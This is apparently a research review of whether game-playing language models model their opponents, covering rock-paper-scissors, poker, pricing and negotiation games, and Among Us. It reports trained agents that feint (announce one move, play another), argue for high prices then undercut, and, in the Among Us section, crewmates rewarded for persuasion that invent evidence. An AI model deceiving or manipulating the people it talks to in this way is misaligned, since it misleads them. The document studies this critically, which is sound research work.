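For example, suppose the rival will play rock with probability 0.6 and paper and scissors with 0.2 each, while the learner expects 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

$$\text{ISE} = -\left(0.6 \ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2}\right) \approx -0.105$$

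GameTalk gives 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The best reply here is paper, which wins 60% of the time and ties 20%. It earns $0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$ points on average, so LO is 1.4. If the learner plays paper 70% of the time and scissors 30%, its SRP is 0.85. It would average 1.14 points if its belief about the opponent were correct, but its actual average is 1.16.

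Conchello Vendrell and colleagues prove that the three signals bound the learner's true expected payoff:

$$\text{SRP}\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min}) + U_{\min} - C\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ISE}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[u] \;\le\; \text{LO}$$

The constant $C$ is the range of possible payoffs, which is 2 here. The upper bound follows from the definition of LO, since no reply can do better than the best reply. The lower bound is the payoff the learner should expect given its belief, minus the most that an error of that size could reduce that payoff, which is calculated using Pinsker's inequality. In the example, the bounds are 0.68 and 1.4.

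The theorem makes only a favourable situation necessary for a high payoff, although Conchello Vendrell and colleagues interpret it as also requiring an accurate belief and a good choice of move. All three together are sufficient, because a learner with an ISE of 0 and an SRP of 1 earns exactly LO. But a learner with very inaccurate beliefs can still earn a lot if its usual move happens to be the right one. At an ISE of −0.85, for instance, the lower bound subtracts 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, so it guarantees almost nothing.

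### The game without Paper

The researchers compared rewards in a version of the game where the learner can't play paper. They chose this version to keep the learner from settling on a strategy that ignored the conversation.

It helps to know how well the learner should do. Score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose the rival knows about the restriction. If the learner plays rock with probability $p$ and scissors otherwise, the rival earns $2p - 1$ with paper, $1 - p$ with rock and $-p$ with scissors. The learner does best by making the larger of the first two as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

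$$2p - 1 = 1 - p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So in equilibrium the learner plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and loses a third of a point per game on average.

In the experiment, however, only the learner's prompt mentioned the restriction, and it added that the rival was unaware of it. Against an unaware rival that followed the ordinary equilibrium, the learner would break even on average with rock or scissors, so the right benchmark is 0, not −1/3. The untrained model averaged −0.32, so the rival probably wasn't playing at random, and the untrained model was playing badly against it.

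All the trained agents in the table learned through GRPO, and the extra rewards came on top of the reward for the game's result.

| Reward | Wins | Losses | ISE | SRP | LO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.3% | 49.1% | −0.77 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| Game result only | 41.7% | 31.4% | −0.81 | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| Plus prediction (ISE) | 21.2% | 43.5% | −0.71 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Plus influence (LO) | 56.1% | 15.8% | −0.85 | 0.55 | 1.50 |
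| Plus influence and natural-sounding messages | 56.9% | 17.1% | −0.95 | 0.44 | 1.55 |

The prediction reward produced the most accurate beliefs in the table, but only four percentage points more wins than no training and about half as many wins as rewarding the game result alone. The influence reward produced the most wins, with beliefs slightly less accurate than the untrained model's. The influence-trained agent's messages had become terse and unnatural, so the researchers added the last reward, which is based on another language model's judgement.

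### Why this is weak evidence against prediction

The prediction reward never produced a good predictor. An agent that always answered "one third each" would get an ISE of about −0.70 against a rival that plays one move 90% of the time, and a better score against a less predictable rival. So −0.71 is a poor score unless the rival was nearly certain of its move. The experiment compared poor beliefs with slightly better ones and found a slightly higher win rate than without training.

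The prediction reward also didn't teach the agent to use its beliefs. The researchers planned to add a reward for SRP, which would have done this, but dropped it when the prediction reward didn't increase wins. The most informative condition, which would reward both good predictions and good replies to them, is therefore missing. The two extra rewards may also have differed in strength, since the published settings give the influence reward a weight of 10 and list no weight for the prediction reward.

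The numbers are also noisy. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues report no error bars, and their side experiments show how much the results depend on other settings. In one, they used only the game result as the reward and doubled the number of weights that training could change. That agent had more accurate beliefs than the one trained to predict (an ISE of −0.61) and won 45% of its games. Across the side experiments with this reward, the win rate ranged from 14% to 58%, a range that includes almost every win rate in the table. The loss rates are more convincing, because all of those agents lost at least 27% of their games, while the two agents trained for influence lost 16% and 17%. The influence reward probably helped, but the effect of the prediction reward is much less clear.

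A more basic problem is how the researchers measured beliefs. Both models reason privately before choosing a move during play, but they had to state their probabilities for the signals without that reasoning. The difference mattered in a side experiment with a much weaker KL penalty, where the agent learned to play scissors every time and averaged 1.30 points, although its measured LO was only 1.12. The theorem rules this out when the probabilities are exact, so the rival must have been playing differently from what it stated. ISE compares the learner's belief with those stated probabilities, so a learner could get a worse score for correctly predicting the rival's real move. The apparent decline in beliefs under the influence reward might be partly an artefact of this.

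The agent that always played scissors is nevertheless the clearest case of winning without using beliefs. Against this particular rival, it won 57.9% of its games, slightly more than either agent trained for influence, though it also lost more often. Its SRP was 0, so scissors was the worst available move against the belief it stated, and the researchers found that it largely ignored the conversation.

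### Feints that work on one listener

The published conversations show how the influence-trained agents won. In one, the rival announces that it will probably play rock. In its private notes, the agent plans to counter rock with scissors, even though it notes in the same passage that rock beats scissors. It then sends the single word "rock", the rival switches to paper, and the agent wins with scissors. Its final private note still says that the rival has chosen rock and that scissors will counter it. The agent was wrong about the rival's move and wrong about how to counter it, and it won because the two errors cancelled out. Private reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but this is hard to read as a planned deception.

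The agent with the added naturalness reward provides better evidence of belief use. Its rival announces paper, the agent suggests rock, and the rival sticks with paper. The agent then correctly reasons that scissors beats paper. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues describe the suggestion as a feint to reinforce the rival's inclination. It may have been, but the agent only had to believe the rival's announcement to conclude that scissors would win.

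The fixed opponent in the first conversation behaved like what Crawford calls a believer, because it heard "rock" and played paper. Saying one thing and playing another works on every believer, so a reward for influence can teach this habit without teaching the agent to recognise believers. A simple test would be to replace the opponent with one that expects the feint and plays rock. An agent that tracks its listener should switch from scissors to paper after some experience, while an agent with a fixed trick should keep playing scissors and losing. GameTalk used the same opponent for training and testing, so its results are compatible with either kind of agent.

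### The full game and two market games

In the main experiment, the learner could play all three moves and received the game, influence and naturalness rewards together. The untrained model won 31% of its games. GRPO raised this to 73%, DPO to 71% and STaR to 51%.

The signals, taken at face value, suggest a different explanation here: the agents mostly learned to act on what they could already predict. Before training, the measured LO was already 1.58, so the rival was easy to beat, but the untrained model's average payoff was only 1.00, the same as random play. GRPO and DPO raised the payoff to about 1.6, while LO fell slightly even though it was part of the reward. ISE barely moved. SRP rose from 0.52 to 0.84 under GRPO and 0.88 under DPO, so the trained agents' moves fitted their stated beliefs much better. STaR had the most accurate beliefs and the highest LO of all, but the fewest wins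 among the trained agents. However, GRPO's payoff of 1.63 again exceeds its measured LO of 1.51, so the real LO may have risen unnoticed.

The second game is Bertrand competition, in which two sellers set prices over five rounds and the cheaper one makes all the sales. The score is the learner's profit divided by the maximum a monopolist could make, so perfect cooperation would give each seller 0.5. The untrained model sometimes sold below cost and scored −0.12. Training with GRPO raised the score to 0.22, and training with DPO raised it to 0.44. The DPO agent argued for high prices and then undercut them. Its LO rose, but its ISE fell from −1.43 to −1.65.

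One published conversation shows that this strategy needed little precision. The two sellers offer face cream that costs $70 to produce, and nobody buys above $300. The rival charges $150, $135, $140, $145 and $145, and the agent charges between $110 and $124. The agent earned about 76% of what it would have made by predicting the rival's price accurately and undercutting it by a dollar each round. After every round, the rival received a message that it had earned nothing, but it never tried a price below $135.

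The third game is a negotiation over how many units a shop will buy from a wholesaler and at what price. The learner is the buyer and receives a bargaining-power score, where 0.5 means the two sides are evenly matched. DPO raised the learner's score from 0.38 to 0.82 and GRPO to 0.75, while STaR lowered it to 0.34. This game has no belief signals because the players' offers make their intentions public.

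In the published example, the seller's costs are $40 per pair of boots, but it first offers ten pairs at $30. It finally accepts $8.33 a pair for fifteen, losing $475 when it could have refused and lost nothing. Even a buyer with no idea what the seller was thinking could have got a good deal from this seller. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would do against a competent negotiator, and Conchello Vendrell and colleagues did not test them against people.

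### When predictions do lead to wins

Other work suggests that prediction helps a lot when a model uses it to choose its move. Riemer and colleagues calculated that, against opponents that repeated one move, LLAMA-2 70B would have scored about 0.05 points per round below the best possible score if it had played the best reply to its own predictions. It actually scored 0.97 points per round below.

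Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built this connection into an agent that sends no messages and needs no additional training. A language model writes several hypotheses about the opponent in plain English, such as "the opponent counters my previous move". It then uses each hypothesis to predict what the opponent will do next, and the software updates the hypothesis's value $V$ after each observation:

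$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once a hypothesis passes 0.7, which takes three or four correct predictions in a row, the agent plans from it until its value drops below that level again. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played by moving around a map and collecting items, the agent's reward was near zero or negative before it had a validated hypothesis and high afterwards.

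A follow-up gives more direct evidence that the agent's predictions determine its results. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) had the agent play 300 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors against each of seven programs and compared it with 218 people. Each program followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. The agent, running on GPT-4o, won 74–77% of rounds against three of the four simplest programs. Without the hypothesis module, it won 14–50% against the simple ones. Giving the agent a description of the program's true strategy, with nothing else changed, raised its win rate above 80% against six of the seven. The main difficulty was therefore finding the right hypothesis, since the agent could easily use one it was given.

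The exception among the simple programs was one that copied the player's previous move. The agent often misread it as playing whatever would beat that move, and did worse than chance. GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning did better than chance against the same program, so acting consistently on a wrong belief can be worse than having no belief. This result is strong evidence that the agent uses its beliefs, but as with Cicero, it does so because of its design and not because of training.

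*Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests how well language models can identify players' strategies without conversing or playing themselves. The models watched two programs play 200 rounds and repeatedly named each program's strategy from a list of 19. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model named both strategies correctly.

| Model | Rock-heavy player against constant paper | Two players with different mixes | A player that reacts to the previous move |
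|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models are now far less capable than the best current ones. The task was also harder than it looks, because the models were given at most the last 50 rounds. One strategy in the second match plays rock a sixth of the time, and a similar one on the list plays it a quarter of the time. Over 50 rounds, the first would play rock about 8 times and the second 12 or 13 times. Chance alone typically shifts such counts by about 3, so even an ideal observer would often have confused the two strategies.

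The near-total failure in the last column may be partly due to the prompt, which instructed the models to count how often each player used each move and find the closest match on the list. Counting moves can't show that one player is reacting to the other. Wang and Liu also describe the other player in that match inconsistently, as favouring paper in the main text and as uniformly random in the strategy list. They present their scores as a proxy for theory of mind, but even that may be too strong, because a model can match move frequencies to a list without considering what either player knows or wants.

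## Poker: bets as messages, and winning without a model of the opponent

A bet in poker is also a message, but unlike an announcement in rock-paper-scissors, it puts chips at risk, so even a suspicious opponent learns something from it. Poker programs have beaten the best human players without modelling them individually, so winning at poker is weak evidence of theory of mind.

### One decision in Kuhn poker

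Kuhn poker is the smallest version of the game that still has bluffing. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and nobody sees the third card. The first player either checks, which adds nothing to the pot, or bets one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

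Suppose you play second, hold the Queen and face a bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to have the Jack or the King. If this opponent always bets the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in three, the chance that the bet is a bluff is

$$P(\text{Jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac14$$

The pot now holds three chips and a call costs one. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips against a Jack and loses one against a King, so its average gain is $\tfrac14 \cdot 3 - \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = 0$ and the two choices are equally good. If the opponent bluffs half the time instead, the chance of a bluff is 1/3 and calling gains an average of $\tfrac13 \cdot 3 - \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = \tfrac13$ of a chip over folding.

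The opponent's equilibrium bluff rate here is one in three, and you have an equilibrium rate for calling with the Queen, also one in three. If you call at that rate and always call with the King, an opponent who bets the Jack wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise. That averages a loss of one chip, the same as checking and losing the ante. Calling with the Queen one time in three, combined with equilibrium play for the other cards, wins you at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average as the second player, against any opponent.

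But the rule gains little from an opponent's mistakes. Against someone who bluffs half the time, it gains 1/9 of a chip per decision over always folding, while always calling gains 1/3. Playing for the larger gain is called exploitation, and it requires an estimate of this opponent's bluff rate. It is also risky, because an opponent who notices can stop bluffing, and then each call with the Queen loses a chip.

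Equilibrium players may still have beliefs about hidden cards, such as the 1/4 above, but these beliefs are the same for every opponent. A player can also follow the rule without calculating them.

The programs that beat professionals relied mainly on this kind of play. Libratus, which defeated top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, used heuristics, a simplified version of the game and game-theoretic algorithms, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Contests between programs mostly avoided opponent modelling by treating each hand as independent, according to *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The approach still works very well. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that approximates an equilibrium and beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the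 larger of the two forced opening bets. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead describes an agent that exploits weak opponents to win more from them in small poker games, while staying competitive against equilibrium play.

### Self-play on three cards

Researchers have trained language models on Kuhn poker mainly to improve the models' general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and the trading game Simple Negotiation. The only reward was for the game's outcome, so no part of the reward referred to the opponent's cards or habits.

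The two seats in Kuhn poker are not equally good, so a win from the worse seat should count for more. The method keeps a running average $b$ of the reward $R$ for each game and seat, and uses the difference as the advantage $A$:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Without the separate averages, the model's reasoning before each move shrank to almost nothing and its score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%.

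With them, 400 training updates on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks of maths and general reasoning from 34.0% to 43.4%. Training on all three games gave 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model gave 39.7%, and reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems gave 46.0%.

This is a surprisingly large gain from a game with three cards, but it depended heavily on the starting model. Three base models, which had not been instruction-tuned, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while three models that already had further training in following instructions or reasoning gained only 1.4 to 2.0. The game results follow the same pattern. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 21.5% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player choosing moves at random (31.3%). Training on Kuhn poker raised this to 48.5%, the same rate as the instruction-tuned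 model without any game training. Much of what the base model learned was probably how to work through a problem and give an answer in the required form.

Training against a fixed opponent produced worse results. A model trained on Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite averaged 33.4% on the benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as exploiting a static strategy. That may be right, but a model trained by self-play on all three games won a similar share of its poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the win rate alone doesn't show that the first model learned to exploit a particular opponent's weakness.

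The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and maths solutions. Late in training, 78% of the game samples contained expected-value calculations and 72% went through the possible cases one by one. Both habits are useful, but neither requires a model of the opponent. In one published example, the player holds the Jack, faces a bet, and works out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one. The calculation is correct against any opponent, because a Jack loses to both other cards.

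In another example, the player does reason about its opponent, but incorrectly. It notes that the opponent held the King in both previous rounds and concludes that the opponent "likely has strong cards or bluffs consistently", although earlier deals give no information about the current card. It then considers betting its own Jack to exploit an opponent who calls too often, but bluffing is the wrong response to someone who always calls.

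### A test against perfect play

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, started from Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to reason, and trained it by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. They modified GRPO so that each response gets credit only for rewards that come after it and is compared with other responses from the same seat. They then tested the models against an exact equilibrium player in 1,000 games of Kuhn poker.

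| Player | Chips per hand, playing first | Chips per hand, playing second |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | −0.056 | +0.056 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | −0.148 | −0.141 |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | −0.107 | −0.103 |
| Self-play on all three games | −0.114 | −0.141 |
| Trained on Kuhn poker against the equilibrium player | −0.114 | −0.117 |

Luck alone typically shifts the average result over 1,000 hands by about 0.04 chips, so most of these improvements are hard to distinguish from noise. All the trained models also lost chips when playing second, a position where perfect play wins chips, so they were still making plain mistakes such as calling with a Jack or folding a King.

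This test could not have detected opponent modelling, because an equilibrium player has no weaknesses to exploit. Someone who always calls with the Queen gets the same average result against it as someone who never does. Testing whether a model adapts requires opponents with known faults, such as one that bluffs half the time and one that never bluffs.

The gains were clearer in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, two betting rounds and a shared card and was not used in training. On a scale where 0 is the worst result the researchers observed and 100 is perfect play, the untrained model scored about 26 and the model trained on Kuhn poker scored 63. But a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, scored 43, so nearly half of the improvement was possible without practice at reasoning about hidden cards.

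Yuan and colleagues also put the model trained on all three games into systems where several copies solve problems together. Its average on seven maths and question-answering benchmarks rose from 72.5% to 76.0% in a debate system and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative one. The largest gain was 10 percentage points on the AIME maths competition, or three questions out of thirty.

MARSHAL attributes part of this to "intent recognition", which it calls a key component of theory of mind, and gives two examples. In Hanabi, a partner points out the model's only red card, and the model considers whether the partner wants it to play that card. In the cooperative system, the model guesses that a partner is unsure of the answer because the partner has not ended the conversation. These inferences are sensible, but without a count of how often the untrained model makes them, they don't show that training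 on games was responsible. Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL scored a model's beliefs about an opponent's cards or habits.

### Asking for beliefs about the cards

Nobody seems to have published a method for training language models to state beliefs about an opponent's cards, but Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured such beliefs in models without special training. They had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and three other games. After each move, they used a separate prompt to ask the model for probabilities over what the opponent was hiding. They compared the answers with the probabilities that would be correct against an equilibrium player.

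They measured the error as total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. In the Queen example, the correct belief is 1/4 for the Jack and 3/4 for the King, so a player who ignored the bet and still said 50–50 would be off by 0.25.

The models' stated beliefs were off by 0.25 to 0.29 on average across the games, while a simple rule that never updated its beliefs was off by only 0.17 to 0.23. The models' moves also did not follow their stated beliefs closely. In the match-ups where a model's moves mostly depended on the situation, Qwen2.5-14B chose a best reply to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral-Nemo 17 points more often, and OLMo-2-13B slightly less often than chance. In the main run of Kuhn poker, OLMo's move did not depend on its card, though a different version of the prompt had given different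 results.

These models are well behind current ones. The two prompts also described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch between beliefs and moves. One of the four opponents always bet, so its bets carried no information and 50–50 was the right belief when holding the Queen, but the scoring counts this as an error of 0.25. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises correct beliefs about a particular opponent. It therefore measures whether a model interprets bets as if an equilibrium player had made them. A test of opponent modelling would need a different answer key for each opponent.

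Other game-playing systems do learn beliefs about hidden cards. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) trains a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to generate hidden situations that fit what a player has seen. The system weights each situation by how likely it would be under the system's current strategy. So the system can have detailed beliefs about the cards while assuming every opponent plays as it does.

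Such beliefs can also arise when training doesn't explicitly target them. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent for Indian rummy and a probe trained to read the opponent's hand from the agent's activations. The 13 cards the probe ranked most likely covered 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand than card counting did. The agent had evidently inferred something from which cards the opponent took and discarded. This makes it harder to assume that a policy trained by reinforcement learning contains no beliefs, though it doesn't show that the agent used the information. Similar studies of language models, including *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), use a larger version of Kuhn poker.

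### Reading an agent's notes on its opponents

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) looked for opponent models in notes that players wrote for themselves. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas hold'em together for up to 100 hands per session. In 10 of the 20 sessions, the players could keep a file of notes between hands. In half of the sessions with notes and half of those without, the players also received advice on poker strategy.

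Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the notes from 0 to 5. A general trait such as "aggressive player" scored 2, a prediction of what an opponent would do in a given situation scored 3, a plan based on such a prediction scored 4, and a note about how the opponent viewed the player scored 5. GPT-4o gave the same score to 79.5% of a sample of the notes.

Players with notes typically reached level 3 within 15 hands, and some reached level 5. Strategy advice made little difference to the level. Players without notes scored 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind.

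The zeros are not very informative, because the players without memory seem to have had nothing to score. The scores are for the contents of note files, which these players were not allowed to create. The 2,950 scored snapshots are about what three players would produce over 100 hands in each of the ten sessions with notes. The players without memory may have formed similar opinions of their opponents during play, since they could still see the game in their context.

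Lin and Hou also write that the opponent models appeared without prompting. But the instructions for players without strategy advice included tracking their opponents, which is a fairly direct request for an opponent model.

The evidence that players departed from equilibrium to exploit each other is weak too. Among players with strategy advice, those with notes followed a standard chart for opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without notes. Under the chart, a player raises with the best 15–25% of hands and folds the rest. Lin and Hou acknowledge that good play with three players means playing 45–55% of hands, so the chart is not an equilibrium strategy. Departing from it could be exploitation, a move towards the equilibrium, or less consistent play. The experiment can't show whether notes helped players win, because at each table either all the players had them or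 none did.

Two further checks tested whether the notes were accurate and whether they affected play. Of 56 labels such as "aggressive", 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because all the players were copies of one model and so differed little. More emphatic labels did tend to go with larger real differences (a correlation of 0.36). After first labelling an opponent, players changed their behaviour towards it about twice as much as players without notes did around arbitrary points in a session, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

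In the most persuasive example, a player writes that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", the third of four betting rounds. The player later raises with a weak hand in three consecutive rounds until Doyle folds. A player acting on its beliefs would behave this way, but players without notes also bluffed, in 14–20% of hands, and one success doesn't show that the note caused the bluff. Poker books and commentary contain many remarks like this one, so a language model can easily write them whether or not they guide its next bet.

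Editing the notes would directly test whether a player uses them. If "folds to aggression" were changed to "never folds", a player that uses its notes should stop bluffing Doyle. The experiment should also include opponents that really play differently, so that a note can be clearly right or wrong.

### Models against models

Good explanations don't guarantee good play either. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning improved the style of a model's reasoning about poker but did not produce accurate equilibrium play. The model did much better when it could call a solver, a program that calculates equilibrium strategies. This agent explains its moves in the language of a professional, but its accuracy comes from the solver.

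The largest published contest between language models is in *Game Arena*. Ten models from early 2026 or before played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em without talking. Each pair played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removes much of the luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and beat every opponent. OpenAI's older o3 won 29.7, xAI's Grok 4 won 27.1, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

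The models in the contest could learn about each other because they played in blocks of 100 hands, saw the full history of the block, and saw both players' cards after every hand. They were prompted to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

Grok 4's results look like exploitation at first. It came third overall despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, because it won its good match-ups by large margins, beating GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. An equilibrium player, by contrast, would never lose on average to any opponent but would win less than it could against weak ones.

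But a fixed style could explain the same results. When the first player opened with a raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. GPT-5 mini opened with a raise 98% of the time, so it must often have raised with bad cards, and frequent re-raising works well against that. Grok 4 may therefore have beaten GPT-5 mini without modeling how it played.

Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that winning at poker does not come from a general skill at reading other players. It was one of the two best models at Werewolf in the same project but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. It entered the pot in only 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and folding that often in a two-player game loses a lot of chips against any kind of opponent.

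The main results average over whole blocks, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the full records, so other researchers could compare the first hands of each block with the last. Against an opponent that doesn't change, a model with a fixed style should do about equally well throughout, while a model that learns about its opponent should improve. Both models could adapt, so the comparison would be easier to interpret if one were replaced by a simple program that always bluffs too much.

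## Among Us: rewarding a message by how it changes listeners' beliefs

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) rewarded models for their own beliefs and for how they changed others' beliefs; the models trained on Kuhn poker received neither reward. The Stanford team trained small language models on a text version of Among Us, without transcripts of human games. The models practised identifying the imposter, and each speaker earned points when its message made its teammates surer of the right answer. They won twice as often as models trained on game results alone. The training also produced crewmates that made up evidence, and the reward for speaking probably accounts for little of the improvement.

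### Earlier rewards for informing a partner

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Multi-agent Implicit Communication Through Actions*, used a similar reward for agents that could not talk. They trained neural networks to bid in bridge, where partners can't see each other's cards and can describe them only through their bids. To keep the problem simple, the opposing pair always passed. One network estimated the partner's hand from the bids so far, and another chose a bid using that estimate and the player's own cards. The researchers trained the two in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. The reward for a bid was

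$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \alpha\left[D(b_{\text{best}}, x) - D(b_{\text{new}}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the bidder's actual hand, $b_{\text{new}}$ is the partner's belief about it after the bid, $b_{\text{best}}$ is the most accurate belief the partner held before the bid, and $D$ measures how far a belief is from the truth. A bid earned extra reward if it made the partner's belief about the bidder's hand more accurate than it had ever been. Agents without this term learned faster at first but more slowly later.

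The bids came to carry accurate information. Bridge players often count an ace as 4 points, a king as 3, a queen as 2 and a jack as 1. Agents that opened with one spade held 4.5 points in spades on average, and their partners estimated 4.6 on average. Both partners used the same networks, however, so the close match shows that they shared a convention, and an unfamiliar partner might have read the bid differently.

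In a second experiment, an agent called Guide knew which of three landmarks its partner, Listener, had to reach, but could communicate only by moving. With the extra reward, Guide learned to go to the right landmark and Listener learned to follow. Without it, Listener ignored Guide and settled in the middle of the three. To calculate the reward, Guide used its own belief network as a stand-in for Listener's, which comes close to estimating what another agent believes. But the policy that moved Guide never received this estimate as an input, so after training Guide may simply have had a habit of walking to the goal.

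In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what others did, which they measured by simulating the other actions an agent could have taken. That reward doesn't depend on whether anyone ends up better informed. Oguntola and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting others' beliefs. This reward also helped the adversary when only the adversary received it, raising its average score from −15.17 to −14.01. They trained each agent's own beliefs separately, on the correct answers, so that no agent could learn to state false beliefs to mislead the others.

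In bridge, the bidder has the information its partner is trying to learn. A crewmate in Among Us usually doesn't know who the imposter is, so it has to work this out and persuade others at the same time.

### The game and the hidden survey

In the Stanford version, four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. Each player sees who else is in the room and who is leaving it. Crewmates have tasks to finish in particular rooms and see nothing while they work. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room but then must wait before killing again.

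A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. Everyone speaks twice, in random order, using at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. Then they vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. Nobody leaves if the vote is tied or a majority abstains. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing all their tasks, and the imposter wins once only one crewmate is left.

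Messages in Among Us are cheap talk, but they can refer to real events in the game. A crewmate may have seen Player Green leave the room where the body was. If the crewmate reports this, the other crewmates can't check it unless they were there. An ordinary villager in Werewolf has little to go on except what others say and how they vote.

The players are copies of RWKV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team chose it because a game can take tens of thousands of tokens per player, and the compute it needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

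Before the discussion and after every message, the software prompts each living crewmate to say whom it would vote for if it had to vote immediately, and records the probability the model gives to each name. The answers stay hidden from the players and don't affect the game, but they provide data for two training signals.

### Learning to listen and to speak

The first signal is the listening loss. If $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau$ is everything a crewmate has seen and heard so far, the loss is

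$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

A crewmate that gives the true imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. At 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The model keeps its average loss low by stating probabilities that match how often each player turns out to be guilty, given the evidence. This is supervised learning, since the game software records who the imposter is and training uses that answer to correct the model.

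No such answer exists for what to say, so the second signal is a reward. The software adds up the living crewmates' beliefs in the true imposter and pays the speaker for the change since the previous survey:

$$B_t = \sum_{k} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_{\text{speak}} = B_t - B_{t'}$$

The sum runs over all living crewmates $k$, including the speaker, and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey.

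Suppose Green is the imposter and has killed Purple, which leaves Yellow, Blue and Pink as the crewmates. Yellow puts the probability that Green is the imposter at 0.5, and Blue and Pink each put it at 0.2, so the sum is 0.9. Yellow then says that Green was leaving the room where the body was. Blue moves to 0.5 and Pink to 0.4, while Yellow stays at 0.5. The sum rises to 1.4, and Yellow's reward is the increase of 0.5.

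Yellow would earn the same 0.5 if it had invented the sighting, because the calculation uses only the listeners' beliefs and the identity of the imposter. If Green had been innocent, the message would probably have drawn suspicion away from the real imposter and made Yellow lose points. The reward therefore penalises messages that persuade listeners of the wrong answer, but not false statements that lead them to the right one.

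The changes over a whole discussion add up to the final sum of listeners' beliefs minus the initial sum. Once the first accuser has convinced everyone, a second crewmate who repeats the accusation gets almost no reward. This gives a witness a reason to speak early, though the random speaking order limits how early.

For imposters, the team reversed the sign of the message reward. If Green is the imposter and accuses Pink, and the crewmates' summed belief that Green is the imposter falls from 1.4 to 1.0, Green earns 0.4. Imposters have no listening loss, since they already know the answer. Both sides also receive the ordinary game reward and the usual KL penalty.

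### Where the extra wins came from

The untrained model won less than 20% of its games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game reward alone raised the win rate substantially, but the crewmates still voted badly. Even a model that could already identify the imposter soon lost that ability and became equally likely to vote for anyone. The game result is very weak evidence of whether a single vote was right, because a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or wrongly and win, depending on how the others vote.

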